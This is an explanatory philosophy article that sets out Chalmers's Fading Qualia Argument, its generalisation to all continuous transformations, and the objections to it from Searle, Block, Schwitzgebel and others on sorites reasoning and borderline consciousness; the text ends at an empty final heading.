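# The General Argument that every continuous transformation preserves consciousness, and how philosophers have resisted it

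## What does a reader need to know before meeting the argument?

The General Argument, in the philosophy of mind, is that if a conscious system changes continuously into another, in steps too small to notice, the second system is conscious too. It extends a narrower and better-known argument about brains and computers, the Fading Qualia Argument. Suppose that surgeons replace the neurons in a person's brain with silicon chips, a few at a time, until none are left. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the person goes on talking and working as before. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argued that the silicon system would be conscious, because neither a sudden nor a gradual loss of consciousness along the way is plausible. The General Argument applies the same reasoning to every kind of continuous change.

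### Consciousness and functional organisation

A system is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that system. Someone biting into a lemon has a conscious experience of sourness, while a patient under a general anaesthetic normally feels nothing as the surgeon cuts. Phenomenal consciousness requires neither intelligence nor self-reflection, so a baby with colic has it. A camera presumably lacks it, even though a camera distinguishes red from green very well.

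Phenomenal properties, or qualia, are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Illusionists hold that these properties only seem to exist, but most parties to this dispute assume they do exist.

Functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. To specify one, on Chalmers's definition, is to give

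1. a number of components,
2. for each component, a number of possible states, and
3. rules for how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and for how the outputs depend on earlier states.

A small example shows how little this leaves in. A system has two components, A and B, each either on or off. Time runs in ticks, the input is a push-button and the output is a bell. A is on at a given tick if someone pressed the button at the previous tick. B switches between on and off if A was on at the previous tick, and otherwise stays as it was. The bell rings if B was on at the previous tick. If both components start off and someone presses the button at tick 1, A comes on at tick 2, B comes on at tick 3, and the bell starts at tick 4 and keeps ringing. Another press silences it three ticks later.

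An electrician could build this from two relays (switches operated by a current) and a clock to keep the ticks. Two people, Ann and Ben, could build it with one playing card each, where "face up" means "on". At each beat of a metronome, a visitor may hand Ann a note, which counts as pressing the button. Ann passes Ben a note if her card was face up on the previous beat. Both then set their cards by the rules, and Ben rings a handbell if his card was face up on the previous beat. The two systems have the same functional organisation, although one consists of copper and springs and the other of people and paper.

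Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. If relay B is on while Ben's card lies face down, the two systems have the same design but are not isomorphs at that moment. Chalmers notes that without the condition about corresponding states, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organisation, even though the twin does not share his experiences.

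The clause about grain is needed because any system has an organisation at many levels. We would learn almost nothing about a brain by describing it as two components, the left and right hemispheres. Chalmers wants a level fine enough to determine everything the system would do in any circumstances. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably enough, though a coarser one might do. Sharing an organisation at that level takes much more than behaving alike, since a clockwork toy could ring its bell on exactly the same occasions as Ann and Ben but have quite different insides.

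### Does the material matter?

Nobody supposes that the relays are conscious, or that Ann, Ben and their cards form a further conscious being. But a brain also has a functional organisation, with about 10^11 neurons as its components, and functionalists hold that this organisation is enough for consciousness. Functionalism rose to prominence in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, its supporters' favourite argument came from Hilary Putnam's 1967 work and relied on multiple realizability, the idea that many different kinds of physical thing can realise the same mental state.

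Zuboff's *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* states the view that a piece of neural activity owes its mental character entirely to its causal role. Some functionalists go further and say that an experience simply is a functional state. Chalmers claims only, in his principle of organisational invariance, that by the laws of nature any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences. One can accept that principle and still think consciousness is something over and above the organisation that gives rise to it.

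People who hold biological views deny that organisation is enough for consciousness, because they think the material also matters, or at least what the material can do. In the best-known statement of this position, *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle held that brains produce mental states through their particular chemical and physical structure, and that a system could copy the formal pattern of the neurons' firing without having the causal powers that produce those states. He left open whether other materials could have these powers. Martians might have minds and brains of quite different stuff, and he compared the question to whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. A biological view therefore allows that an artefact could be conscious, but not that anyone can infer consciousness from organisation alone.

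Both Searle and Ned Block supported their doubts with deliberately outlandish systems. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese operating a large array of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives a question in Chinese, he looks up in an English rule book which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes, or the two together understood Chinese. He was writing about understanding rather than felt experience, but others, including Chalmers, have treated it as an example about consciousness.

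Block's thought experiment was about experience from the start. In it, the population of China takes over the work of a brain's neurons, with each person sending and receiving signals by the same rules. Block wrote in *The China Brain* that there is "prima facie doubt" whether there is anything it is like to be such a system. He called this the Absent Qualia Argument.

Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons looks just as unlikely a basis for consciousness, "and yet it happens". People who had never met a conscious brain would presumably find the idea bizarre. The reply weakens the examples by showing that strangeness is poor evidence against consciousness. But everyone's own case gives them an excellent reason to think that neurons can support consciousness, and they have no such reason for pipes. Chalmers describes the result as a stand-off between intuitions, with little to settle it.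 He introduced gradual replacement to break the stand-off.

### Logical and natural possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and naturally possible if the laws of nature allow it. A stone that floats upwards when released, with nothing pushing or pulling it up, is logically possible but naturally impossible.

Chalmers's argument concerns only natural possibility. He grants that a silicon isomorph with no experience is at least intelligible, and perhaps logically possible, but he denies that the laws of our world permit it. Being able to imagine an unconscious isomorph is therefore no objection to his argument, just as being able to imagine a world without relativity is no objection to Einstein's theory.

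The restriction also means that, even if Chalmers's argument succeeds completely, it supports only a law connecting organisation with experience, roughly as evidence supports a law of physics. It does not show that an unconscious isomorph is a contradiction, or that experiences are nothing more than functional states. A replacement may be naturally possible, in that it breaks no law of nature, even if no surgeon will ever manage it.

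### The heap

A million grains of sand, piled up, make a heap, and removing one grain still leaves a heap. If that is true at every stage, we can repeat the step 999,999 times and conclude that a single grain is a heap. This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for heap. Such arguments reach an absurd conclusion by repeating a small step that looks harmless each time.

The trouble comes from vagueness. Some piles are clearly heaps, some clearly are not, and others are borderline cases, where it seems neither determinately true nor determinately false that the pile is a heap. Three theories of borderline cases will matter later.

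- **Truth-value gaps.** "This is a heap" is neither true nor false of a borderline pile, and supervaluationists add that a statement is true if it comes out true on every acceptable way of drawing a sharp line.
- **Degrees of truth.** "This is a heap" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and each grain removed lowers the degree a little.
- **Epistemicism.** There is an exact number of grains at which the heap ends, but nobody can know which number it is.

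Each of these theories avoids the absurd conclusion because, under each, it is not wholly true that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

A row of brains, each with one more chip than the last, resembles a row of piles, each with one grain fewer. How far the resemblance goes is one of the main points in dispute. A pile can be a borderline case of a heap, but it is far from obvious that a creature can be a borderline case of being conscious. Many people find it hard to make sense of there being only sort of something it is like to be a creature.

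### Where the thought experiment came from

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calls the replacement story "something of an old chestnut" and says he does not know who used it first. It was certainly in circulation by the late 1970s, and people used it for very different purposes.

The roboticist Hans Moravec twice described replacing a brain piece by piece as a way to leave the body, survive and gain a faster mind. In his *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a surgeon, probably a machine, studies a clump of about 100 neurons in a fully awake patient and writes a program that simulates it. Tiny relays let the patient switch between the clump and the program by pressing a button. "There should be no difference", Moravec writes. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. *After Life* (Moravec 1989),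 adapted from his book *Mind Children*, retells the story with a robot surgeon who works down through the brain layer by layer. Moravec assumes that experience continues and does not argue for it.

Zenon Pylyshyn used the case against Searle. In *The 'causal power' of machines* (1980), one of the short replies published with Searle's 1980 paper, Pylyshyn supposed that chips gradually replaced the cells of your brain, each with the same input and output as the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, he said, you would keep speaking just as you do now, except that you would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn thought this an astonishing belief. Like Searle, he was writing about meaning, and he did not ask what the change would feel like.

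Chalmers lists two other papers from the same debate among earlier treatments of neural replacement. Steven Savitt's short note "Searle's demon and the brain simulator reply" came out in 1982, although Chalmers's text at one point dates it to 1980. The demon comes from another reply to Searle, in which John Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons can no longer fire and a demon who stimulates each one as if its neighbours had fired. Thomas Cuda's "Against neural chauvinism" (1985) opposes the view that only neurons can produce a mind.

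Searle then used the story to argue that consciousness and behaviour are distinct, so that either could exist without the other. His patient is going blind, and doctors put chips into the visual cortex, then into more and more of the brain. Searle describes three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged. It might shrink to nothing while reports of red objects still came from the patient's mouth. Or it might stay intact while the body became paralysed. For this argument, the three stories only have to be conceivable. Searle also thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate everything neurons do.

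Later writers sometimes lose this. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, reports Searle as holding that experience would gradually vanish, which is only the middle one of his three stories. Since Searle claims no more than logical possibility for them, a reader can accept all three and still have no quarrel with Chalmers. (The story that ends in paralysis does not bear on organisational invariance anyway, as Chalmers points out, because a system that has lost its behaviour has not kept its organisation.)

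One can also argue directly from replacement to functionalism. In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff reasons that if a gadget with the same causal role can replace one chunk of the brain without changing experience, then a gadget can replace another chunk, and so on through the whole brain. He calls this "an immensely powerful argument for functionalism". Its form is very similar to that of the argument about the heap.

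In his 1995 paper and again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers supposed, for the sake of argument, that the silicon system at the far end has no experience, and then asked what it is like to be the systems in between. His approach differs from arguments that rely on repeating a harmless step.

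## How does the argument from a brain to a silicon system run?

Chalmers argues by reductio. He assumes the opposite of what he wants to show, that the silicon system has no experience, and then looks for consequences too implausible to accept. He calls the system Robot, and it has the same organisation as a conscious person. Chalmers uses himself as that person, but Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the person Dave, which is easier to follow.

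### The replacement series

Chalmers places a long series of systems between Dave and Robot, with each system differing from the one before by a small replacement. In the first, a silicon chip replaces a single neuron. Neurons receive and send electrical signals and chemicals, so the chip needs tiny transducers to convert its inputs into digital signals, and effectors to send out the right pulses and chemicals. The chip can work in any way internally, as long as it responds to every input as the neuron would have. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers allows it to simulate the neuron's processes or look up each output in a stored table.

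In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. If both chips kept all their equipment, one would release chemicals so that the other could detect them and turn them back into a digital signal. Chalmers removes this interface and joins the chips directly, copying the connection between the corresponding chips in Robot. Later systems have larger and larger groups of neighbouring chips, until no neurons remain. Within a group no biochemistry remains, and chips release and detect chemicals only at its edge, where they meet living neurons. If the glial cells that surround neurons turn out to do relevant work, they also count as components, and chips replace them.

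Removing the interfaces matters to the argument. If every chip kept its transducers and effectors, the last system would still pass chemicals around, and someone with a biological view of consciousness could say that the chemicals keep it conscious. Without the interfaces, the last system is a copy of Robot.

Every system in the row has a body, receives the same inputs and shares Dave's fine-grained functional organisation. Each would say and do whatever Dave would in any situation. Chalmers asks what each system experiences, and the answer does not depend on whether they are all the same person. He therefore needs only a set of systems to compare, though one can also picture the row as a single patient having one operation after another.

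### Dave, Joe and Robot

Dave is at a basketball game. He sees the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. Robot, in the same situation, makes the same remarks about the uniforms and the same complaints about its head, but by assumption it feels nothing. What is it like to be the systems in between?

The systems nearest Dave presumably have experiences much like his, and those nearest Robot have little or no experience. Suppose a single number could measure how rich a system's experience is, with Dave at 100 and Robot at 0. If no single replacement lowers the score by more than one point, some system in the row must score between 50 and 51. So either the score falls sharply at some replacement, or some system has experience that is badly degraded but not gone.

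Chalmers calls the degraded system Joe. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe might see a tepid pink, and many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a very mild twinge. Chalmers allows that Joe's colours might instead have darkened almost to black, or changed in a way nobody can imagine. But the brightness and the fine distinctions have to go before experience disappears altogether, because otherwise all of Joe's experience would vanish at once.

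Joe exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise, just as Dave does. The processes that lead Dave to judge that he is seeing bright red have exact counterparts in Joe, so if belief depends on how a system functions, Joe is as sincere as Dave in believing that he is seeing bright red.

### The argument in steps

The Fading Qualia Argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of Dave, is not conscious.
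2. A replacement series connects Dave to Robot, and every system in it has Dave's functional organisation.
3. Dave has rich conscious experience. So, somewhere along the series, consciousness either stops suddenly or fades.
4. Consciousness does not stop suddenly, because that would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature.
5. If consciousness fades, there is a system, Joe, who is conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he feels.
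6. A rational, attentive, conscious subject is not massively mistaken about its own experience.
7. So consciousness does not fade, and the supposition in step 1 is false. Robot is conscious.

Steps 1 to 3 set up two options. Premise 4 rules out one, the sudden stop, and premises 5 and 6 together rule out the other. The argument depends most on premise 6, the introspection premise.

Premise 4 excludes only a large drop, from rich experience to none. Chalmers can therefore allow that a single chip might end the last faint experience, and this is why he denies that his argument is a sorites. None of his steps states the stronger claim that replacing one neuron can never make the difference between consciousness and its absence. Other versions rely on that claim, including Zuboff's and the neuron-by-neuron induction in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026).

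Chalmers gives several reasons for premise 4. If replacing one neuron could end a whole field of experience, surgeons could make that experience vanish and return by switching between the neuron and its chip. Any particular point for the sudden loss, such as when half the neurons have been replaced, would be arbitrary. One can also repeat the experiment inside the crucial neuron, replacing a little of it at a time, until replacing a few molecules ends everything Dave sees and hears. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law in which one quantity jumps like this as another varies smoothly. Some philosophers nevertheless accept that consciousness could stop suddenly.

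Premise 5 depends on a claim about belief. Searle's patient, in the story where experience shrinks to nothing, knows that he is going blind. If Joe were like him, he would have true beliefs about his experience but be unable to express them. Chalmers replies that Joe could not have such beliefs. Joe's remaining neurons are doing what they did in Dave, where they supported thoughts about basketball, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons did. Joe could not be realising with horror that the colours have gone unless beliefs can change without any change in how the system functions.

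The evidence for premise 6 comes from ordinary people, who can generally judge their experience accurately when they are neither distracted nor irrational. Experience does fade when someone is dropping off to sleep, but her functioning fades too, and she does not usually believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, dogs presumably have poorer colour experience than people, and they are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe can still tell apart every wavelength that Dave can. If Joe's experience has faded, it no longer matches his thinking, and in Chalmers's view nothing in familiar cases leads us to expect such a mismatch. One of the main disputes about the argument is whether familiar cases are a good guide to Joe.

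### Why it is not a proof

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all the premises has to accept the conclusion. But premises 4 and 6 are generalisations about the world, and either could be false. Chalmers points out that in this area we cannot even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He claims only that an opponent who holds that Robot is unconscious must accept something stranger than one might have expected, either odd laws of nature or a Joe who is hopelessly wrong about himself.

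He compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for, though it doesn't show which interpretation is right. Similarly, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists sudden loss, gradual fading and persistence of consciousness as the possible outcomes of replacement, and considers which of them different theories imply. Functionalism implies that consciousness persists. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend the integrated information theory of consciousness, must hold that it fades, at least when software simulations replace the neurons and their connections. The paper then supposes that the patient himself advocates their theory, in which case he will go on insisting that he is conscious even though the theory implies that his consciousness is fading.

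Probabilities make the cost easier to see. Anyone who accepts steps 2 and 3 should obey this rule:

P(Robot is not conscious) ≤ P(sudden stop) + P(fading)

Suppose someone gives a sudden stop a probability of 2% and fading 8%. She can then give at most 10% to the view that Robot is unconscious. But under the same rule, someone who starts out 70% sure that silicon cannot support consciousness can stay that sure if he gives a sudden stop and fading a combined probability of at least 70%. The argument therefore changes people's minds only if they find those two outcomes harder to believe than a conscious Robot.

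The initial plausibility of a conscious Robot therefore matters. In an earlier chapter of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues for it separately, on grounds of simplicity. In his own case consciousness always accompanies a certain kind of functioning, but that evidence fits any law of the form "this functioning plus an X-factor produces consciousness", where X is something he has always had, such as being Australian or being within a hundred million miles of a star. Everyone would dismiss these laws as arbitrary, and Chalmers thinks a law requiring cell-based biology is no better. He compares it to adding a clause to Newton's laws that exempts objects made of gold.

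Biology is somewhat less arbitrary than nationality, because brain chemistry is part of the process that produces experience in people, and drugs that interfere with it can abolish experience altogether. But an anaesthetic also changes what the neurons do, so we cannot learn from its effects whether the chemistry matters in itself or only through the functioning it supports. The replacement series separates the chemistry from the functioning, which makes it a useful thought experiment even for people it does not persuade.

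### What Robot's experience would be like

If the argument succeeds, it shows that Robot has experience about as rich as Dave's, because a Robot with only dim experience would be mistaken about that experience in the same way Joe is. But the argument does not show that Robot sees red where Dave sees red.

Suppose that Robot sees blue instead, with all the other colours shifted to match. The systems in the middle might then see various purples. None of them has to be badly wrong about its experience. When they report a vivid colour or two different shades, that is what they experience. They apply the word "red" to an experience that Dave would not call red, but so does Robot, and anyone who takes colour inversion seriously has already accepted that. So premise 6 does not rule out these systems.

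Organisational invariance is the stronger claim that isomorphs have the same experiences. Chalmers supports it with another thought experiment, in which someone switches back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon copy. In 1996 he thought this was the better argument even for the claim that Robot is conscious, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now thinks the Fading Qualia Argument is stronger.

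Mogensen also stresses that the principle is only a conditional and does not imply that silicon isomorphs are possible. If only neurons and glial cells can do what they do in the brain, the principle could still be true, but nothing would follow from it about silicon.

### People and slips of paper

The argument does not depend on anything specific to silicon. Chalmers applies it to any isomorph that can be reached from a conscious brain through a series of small changes that preserve its organisation, and he extends it to systems very different from a brain.

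Chalmers starts by replacing Dave's neurons, one at a time, with tiny people. Each person watches for signals from the neighbours, works out what the neuron would have done and passes on the right stimulation. If they would not fit in a skull, people of normal size could do the same work outside it by radio. Chalmers also gives a version that starts from the silicon system. He enlarges it until it covers many square miles, slows it down until a person could keep up with a chip's inputs, and replaces the chips with people one by one. Both versions lead to something like Block's population of China, though matching Dave's number of neurons would take more people than China has. By the same reasoning as before, Chalmers concludes that the population would support an experience of a basketball game.

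Next, one person takes over the work of two neighbours, keeping a slip of paper at each location to record the state of the neuron that used to be there. This continues until a single person is left, moving among billions of slips and updating each one according to what is written on the others. Chalmers points out that this is in effect Searle's Chinese room, a more famous thought experiment that resembles the water-pipe example but has the man work with written symbols instead of valves. If the system began as a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple, Chalmers thinks it still understands Chinese and sees red.

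The system of slips sees red, not the man, because the system now has the brain's causal pattern. Chalmers calls the man a "causal facilitator", whose job a simple look-up table could do. Chalmers also imagines the man memorising the slips, a few at a time, until no paper is left. The man's head then contains two minds, his own and another whose experiences he does not share.

This process would be very slow. Suppose that there are 10^11 slips, that the man updates one per second without resting, and that each complete round represents a millisecond of brain activity. A round then takes about 3,200 years, and one second of the basketball game or the headache takes more than three million years.

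Chalmers thinks these extensions help the argument, because the Chinese room and the population of China no longer come down to a clash of intuitions. A series of small changes now connects each of them to a conscious brain, and anyone who denies that the last system is conscious has to say what happens to consciousness along the way. He also thinks the way we picture these systems misleads us. If we could watch the slips of paper in the Chinese room at high speed, we would see a whirl of activity that corresponded exactly to the activity in the neurons. The result does not make consciousness easy to achieve. A system of a billion parts with ten states each has 10^(10^9) possible overall states, and another system shares its organisation only if it is reliably disposed to move from each of them to the right successor, which an ordinary heap of paper has no chance of doing.

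The other reading is that an argument which implies that a filing system can have a headache must have a false premise. Mogensen opens his paper by asking whether it is really plausible that every system with the right organisation is conscious, even one made of toilet paper and stones or a crowd with walkie-talkies. By the same probability rule, someone who is 95% sure that the filing system feels nothing, and who accepts that a suitable series of changes leads to it from a brain, must be at least 95% sure that consciousness either stops suddenly or fades along the way. She can then hardly dismiss those outcomes as too bizarre to consider in the silicon case.

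One response is to accept that Robot is conscious but deny that the man with the slips has Dave's organisation. Chalmers's definition makes this difficult, since it sets no condition on speed and doesn't require components to influence one another directly. As long as the man always works from the previous round's slips, he seems to meet it. But a functionalist could require more than the definition does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) requires that whatever would produce the system's responses in other circumstances also contributes to its actual activity, so idle or tacked-on machinery does not count. On this view, a system isn't ruled out just for being weird, and the China brain and similar cases have to be judged individually.

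Without some such extra condition, the extensions show more about what would follow from the argument than about whether it is sound. The strangeness of the slips is poor evidence that they feel nothing, as it was with Block's population. But the introspection premise is poorly supported here too, because all the evidence for it comes from creatures with ordinary brains, and each extension applies it to something less like them. The premise is better supported for a Joe who is half silicon than for a Joe who is half slips of paper, so one can consistently trust the argument for silicon more than the argument for the Chinese room.

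### What the argument assumes

Someone who wants to resist the conclusion about Robot has to reject at least one of the following.

1. There are phenomenal properties, and Dave has them. To deny this is to say that there was never anything of the kind for Robot to have or lack.
2. Chips could replace Dave's neurons while preserving his functional organisation. To deny this is to hold that neurons do something that no substitute could do in their place.
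3. Every system in the series either has experience or does not. To deny this is to allow borderline cases of consciousness.
4. Rich experience does not vanish at a single small step. To deny this is to accept that one neuron, or even a few molecules, could make all the difference.
5. Joe's beliefs depend on his functional organisation. To deny this is to let him be secretly horrified when nothing in the workings of his brain corresponds to the horror.
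6. Rational, attentive, conscious subjects are not massively mistaken about their own experience. To deny this is to accept that a perfectly sane person could see faint pink and be sure that it was bright red.
7. Joe counts as rational and attentive because he functions as Dave does. To deny this is to say that his introspection has broken down, even though every part of him responds exactly as its counterpart in Dave would.

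## Does every continuous transformation preserve consciousness?

Chalmers's replacement series keeps the brain's functional organisation fixed throughout. The General Argument drops that condition, which makes it easy to state. But it then applies equally to a brain that turns into a silicon copy and a brain that turns into a table, so without a further premise it is very hard to believe.

### The argument as an induction

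1. The system at the start of a series is conscious.
2. Each later system differs from the one before it by a change too small for its owner to notice.
3. If a system is conscious, then any system that differs from it by such a small change is also conscious.
4. So the last system in the series is conscious.

Premise 3 is the tolerance premise. The argument is valid, and it has the same form as the argument about the heap.

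Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Slippery Slope Arguments and Discretely Countable Subjects of Experience*, describes the general form of the argument. You pick an obviously conscious system, imagine a series of small changes that ends in a system whose consciousness is disputed, point out how implausible it is that consciousness suddenly disappears at any particular step, and conclude that the disputed system is conscious. The argument also works in reverse. If you start with a proton, which is presumably not conscious, and build it up into a human being by small steps, you can conclude that the human being is not conscious either. The tolerance premise gives us no reason to prefer one direction, because a small change is just as small in reverse. We prefer to start from the human being because each of us knows that he or she is conscious.

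Nobody accepts this kind of argument for most vague words. A smooth series of shades from red to blue, for example, does not persuade anyone that blue is red. Schwitzgebel thinks the argument is more tempting for consciousness because consciousness seems to be all or nothing. He borrows Searle's comparison of consciousness to money. You can have a penny or a million dollars, but having a penny is discretely different from having nothing. Nobody seriously says that there are two and a half conscious beings in the room. If there is no middle ground, the tolerance premise is false only if one tiny change ends consciousness outright, which many people find incredible.

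The narrower argument about neurons can also easily turn into the General Argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* sets out an induction in which every chip preserves the function of the neuron it replaces. But it justifies the claim that the first chip leaves consciousness unchanged on the grounds that one neuron is a negligible change. If being negligible is enough, the chips don't need to preserve function, and the same reasoning covers changes that preserve no particular property.

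### The argument for a continuous path

Some changes happen smoothly, without separate steps. For these, let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let C(t) be 1 if the system is conscious at t and 0 otherwise.

1. C(0) = 1.
2. At every t, C(t) is either 1 or 0.
3. C never jumps. Around every moment there is some stretch of time, however short, in which C keeps the same value.
4. So C(t) = 1 all the way from t = 0 to t = 1.

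To see why, suppose that C is 0 somewhere. Then the unbroken run of consciousness that began at t = 0 must end at some moment s. If C(s) is 1, premise 3 implies that C is still 1 for a short while after s, so the run did not end at s. If C(s) is 0, premise 3 implies that C was already 0 for a short while before s, so the run ended earlier. Both cases contradict the definition of s, so a yes-or-no property that never jumps is constant along the whole path.

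The mathematics is correct, but premise 3 does not follow from the smoothness of the change. If you heat a pan of water smoothly from 20 to 30 degrees, it stops being below 25 degrees at a single instant, although its temperature never jumps. Any yes-or-no property that a thing has at one end of a path and lacks at the other has to jump somewhere in between. So anyone who accepts premise 3 for every path already accepts that no smooth change leads from a conscious thing to an unconscious one. This is the argument's conclusion in different words, so an opponent has little reason to grant the premise.

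### If consciousness comes in degrees

Suppose that consciousness has a level, from 1 for Dave's rich experience down to 0 for none, and that the level falls evenly as chips replace neurons. With Chalmers's figure of 10^11 neurons, each replacement lowers the level by 0.00000000001. Every system has almost exactly as much experience as the one before, yet the last has none.

More generally, let L(k) be the level after k replacements. If no single replacement changes the level by more than ε, then n of them satisfy

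|L(n) − L(0)| ≤ n × ε

With n = 10^11 and ε = 10^-11, the right-hand side is 1, so the rule allows a complete loss even though each step is small.

The same thing happens with differences that people cannot notice. Chalmers points out that there may be nine intermediate shades between a dark red and a slightly darker red, with no two neighbours distinguishable. He mentions this as a loophole in his other thought experiment, about switching between circuits, and thinks it harmless there because it allows only very mild changes of colour. The loophole is much more serious in the General Argument, because the series can have any number of steps.

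To get the conclusion back, we need a premise that rules out the middle levels. Suppose no system in the series could have a level above 0 but below 0.9. Then a series that starts at 1 could reach 0 only by dropping at least 0.9 in a single step. If we can also rule out such a drop, the level never falls below 0.9. This argument allows quite large steps because it relies mainly on the gap between 0 and 0.9.

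Chalmers's introspection premise creates a gap between level 0 and every level above it. At level 0.5, or even 0.01, Joe is a conscious subject who believes that his experience is rich and is badly wrong. No such mistake is possible at level 0 because, as Chalmers says, there is "nobody in there to be wrong".

### Is Chalmers's argument a sorites after all?

Chalmers thinks his argument only superficially resembles a sorites. A sorites works by treating a continuum as if it were a dichotomy, such as heap and non-heap. Chalmers acknowledges the continuum and argues, on independent grounds, that nothing can occupy the middle of it.

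This answer may not be enough, because "massively mistaken" is itself vague. A Joe at 0.99 is only slightly wrong about his experience, as ordinary people often are about theirs, and it is unclear at what point the mistake becomes massive. A critic might suspect that the answer only shifts the sorites problem to the phrase "massively mistaken" instead of solving it.

The argument still works, though, if the limit is 0.9, 0.7 or some other figure. If the introspection premise allows degrees of consciousness down to 0.7, consciousness has to drop from at least 0.7 to 0 at a single replacement. If it allows them down to 0.5, the drop is still at least 0.5. Any reasonable limit leaves an enormous drop, and Chalmers needs only the premise that enormous drops do not happen. With the heap, by contrast, the step across the line is one grain wherever we draw it. So Chalmers is right that his argument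 isn't a sorites.

Chalmers's defence requires Joe's beliefs to stay the same while his experience fades, because that mismatch makes Joe mistaken. If a change dims the beliefs along with the experience, nobody need be mistaken at any stage, and the introspection premise does not rule out the change. The defence also requires each middle system to be either definitely conscious or definitely not, because a borderline case of a conscious subject would not definitely be mistaken about anything.

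### Sleep, ancestors and a proton

We can test the General Argument by looking for smooth changes that seem to end consciousness, such as falling asleep. Sleep doesn't threaten Chalmers's argument, because a sleeper's functioning fades along with her experience, but the General Argument covers every continuous change, whether or not functioning is preserved. A sleepy person may notice that she is sleepier than she was ten minutes ago, but she doesn't notice the change from one millisecond to the next, and the tolerance premise concerns only these small steps. If she ends up in a sleep with no experience at all, the General Argument's conclusion is false, and so is at least one of its premises.

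Anaesthesia is a more controlled case, since we can imagine the drug reaching the brain one molecule at a time. By the tolerance premise, no single molecule makes the difference between being conscious and being unconscious, so every anaesthetised patient stays conscious throughout the operation.

A defender might reply, with some justification, that sleep and anaesthesia do not really end consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, points out that people have experiences in dreams, that they often report dreams even from outside REM sleep (the stage best known for long, story-like dreams), and that some patients apparently have experiences under general anaesthesia. So falling asleep is not the same as losing consciousness. But the General Argument requires that nobody has ever passed smoothly from experience to no experience,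 even in the deepest sleep, under the heaviest dose of anaesthetic or in dying, and a single such case would refute it.

Longer series lead to stranger conclusions. Chalmers mentions going back along the evolutionary chain from people to trilobites. Schwitzgebel recalls an ethologist who suggested that the line between conscious and unconscious animals falls exactly between toads and frogs, and replies that we could construct a finer series from toad to frog. If we trace the evolutionary series back far enough, the tolerance premise implies that single cells are conscious. Human development also connects us to a single cell, and much faster. A fertilised egg is presumably not conscious and a baby presumably is. Birth is an important event, but it is not clear that it changes the brain enough to be the dividing line.

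Schwitzgebel's most extreme toy example is a human being who loses one molecule at a time until a single proton remains. For most of the series, what is left is a corpse, and then only a small part of one. Yet the tolerance premise implies that consciousness is preserved at every step, so that even the proton is conscious.

Functioning changes in all these cases, so Chalmers can accept that consciousness fades away, but someone who relies on the General Argument cannot. The evidence that people sometimes have no experience isn't perfect, but it is much better than the evidence for the tolerance premise, which is little more than the feeling that one molecule couldn't matter. So nobody should believe that Robot is conscious merely because the steps leading to it are small. The case that Robot is conscious has to rest on the preservation of function and on the introspection premise.

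### Four possible answers

In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) sets out four options for what to say about a series that runs from a human being to a proton. He describes the options as exclusive and exhaustive, and applies them to conscious systems in general. Each has a different effect on the General Argument.

| Option | The series from human to proton | The General Argument |
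|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism: nothing is conscious | No member is conscious | Premise 1 is false |
| Panpsychism: everything is conscious | Every member is conscious | The conclusion is true |
| Saltation: there is a sharp line | One small step ends consciousness | The tolerance premise is false |
| Indeterminacy: there are borderline cases | Some members are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not | The tolerance premise is not wholly true |

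Schwitzgebel defends indeterminacy. He also argues that supporters of the two extreme options must still choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. If every electron is conscious, panpsychists still have to say whether every pair of electrons is a further conscious system, and whether every scattered collection of particles is too, including three in your left foot and one in a distant galaxy. If every collection is conscious, each particle in your body belongs to perhaps 10^(10^79) different conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather say that only some combinations are conscious, and then they need to explain where combinations stop being conscious.

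Eliminativists have a similar problem. They may reject the philosophers' notion of phenomenal consciousness as hopelessly confused, but they presumably still want a word for what an awake person has and a stone lacks. Schwitzgebel calls it "quasi-consciousness", meaning whatever scientifically respectable psychological property best fits the standard examples. In a series from a human being to a proton, the human being has this property and the proton doesn't, so eliminativists still face the question of how it disappears.

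### Accepting the conclusion

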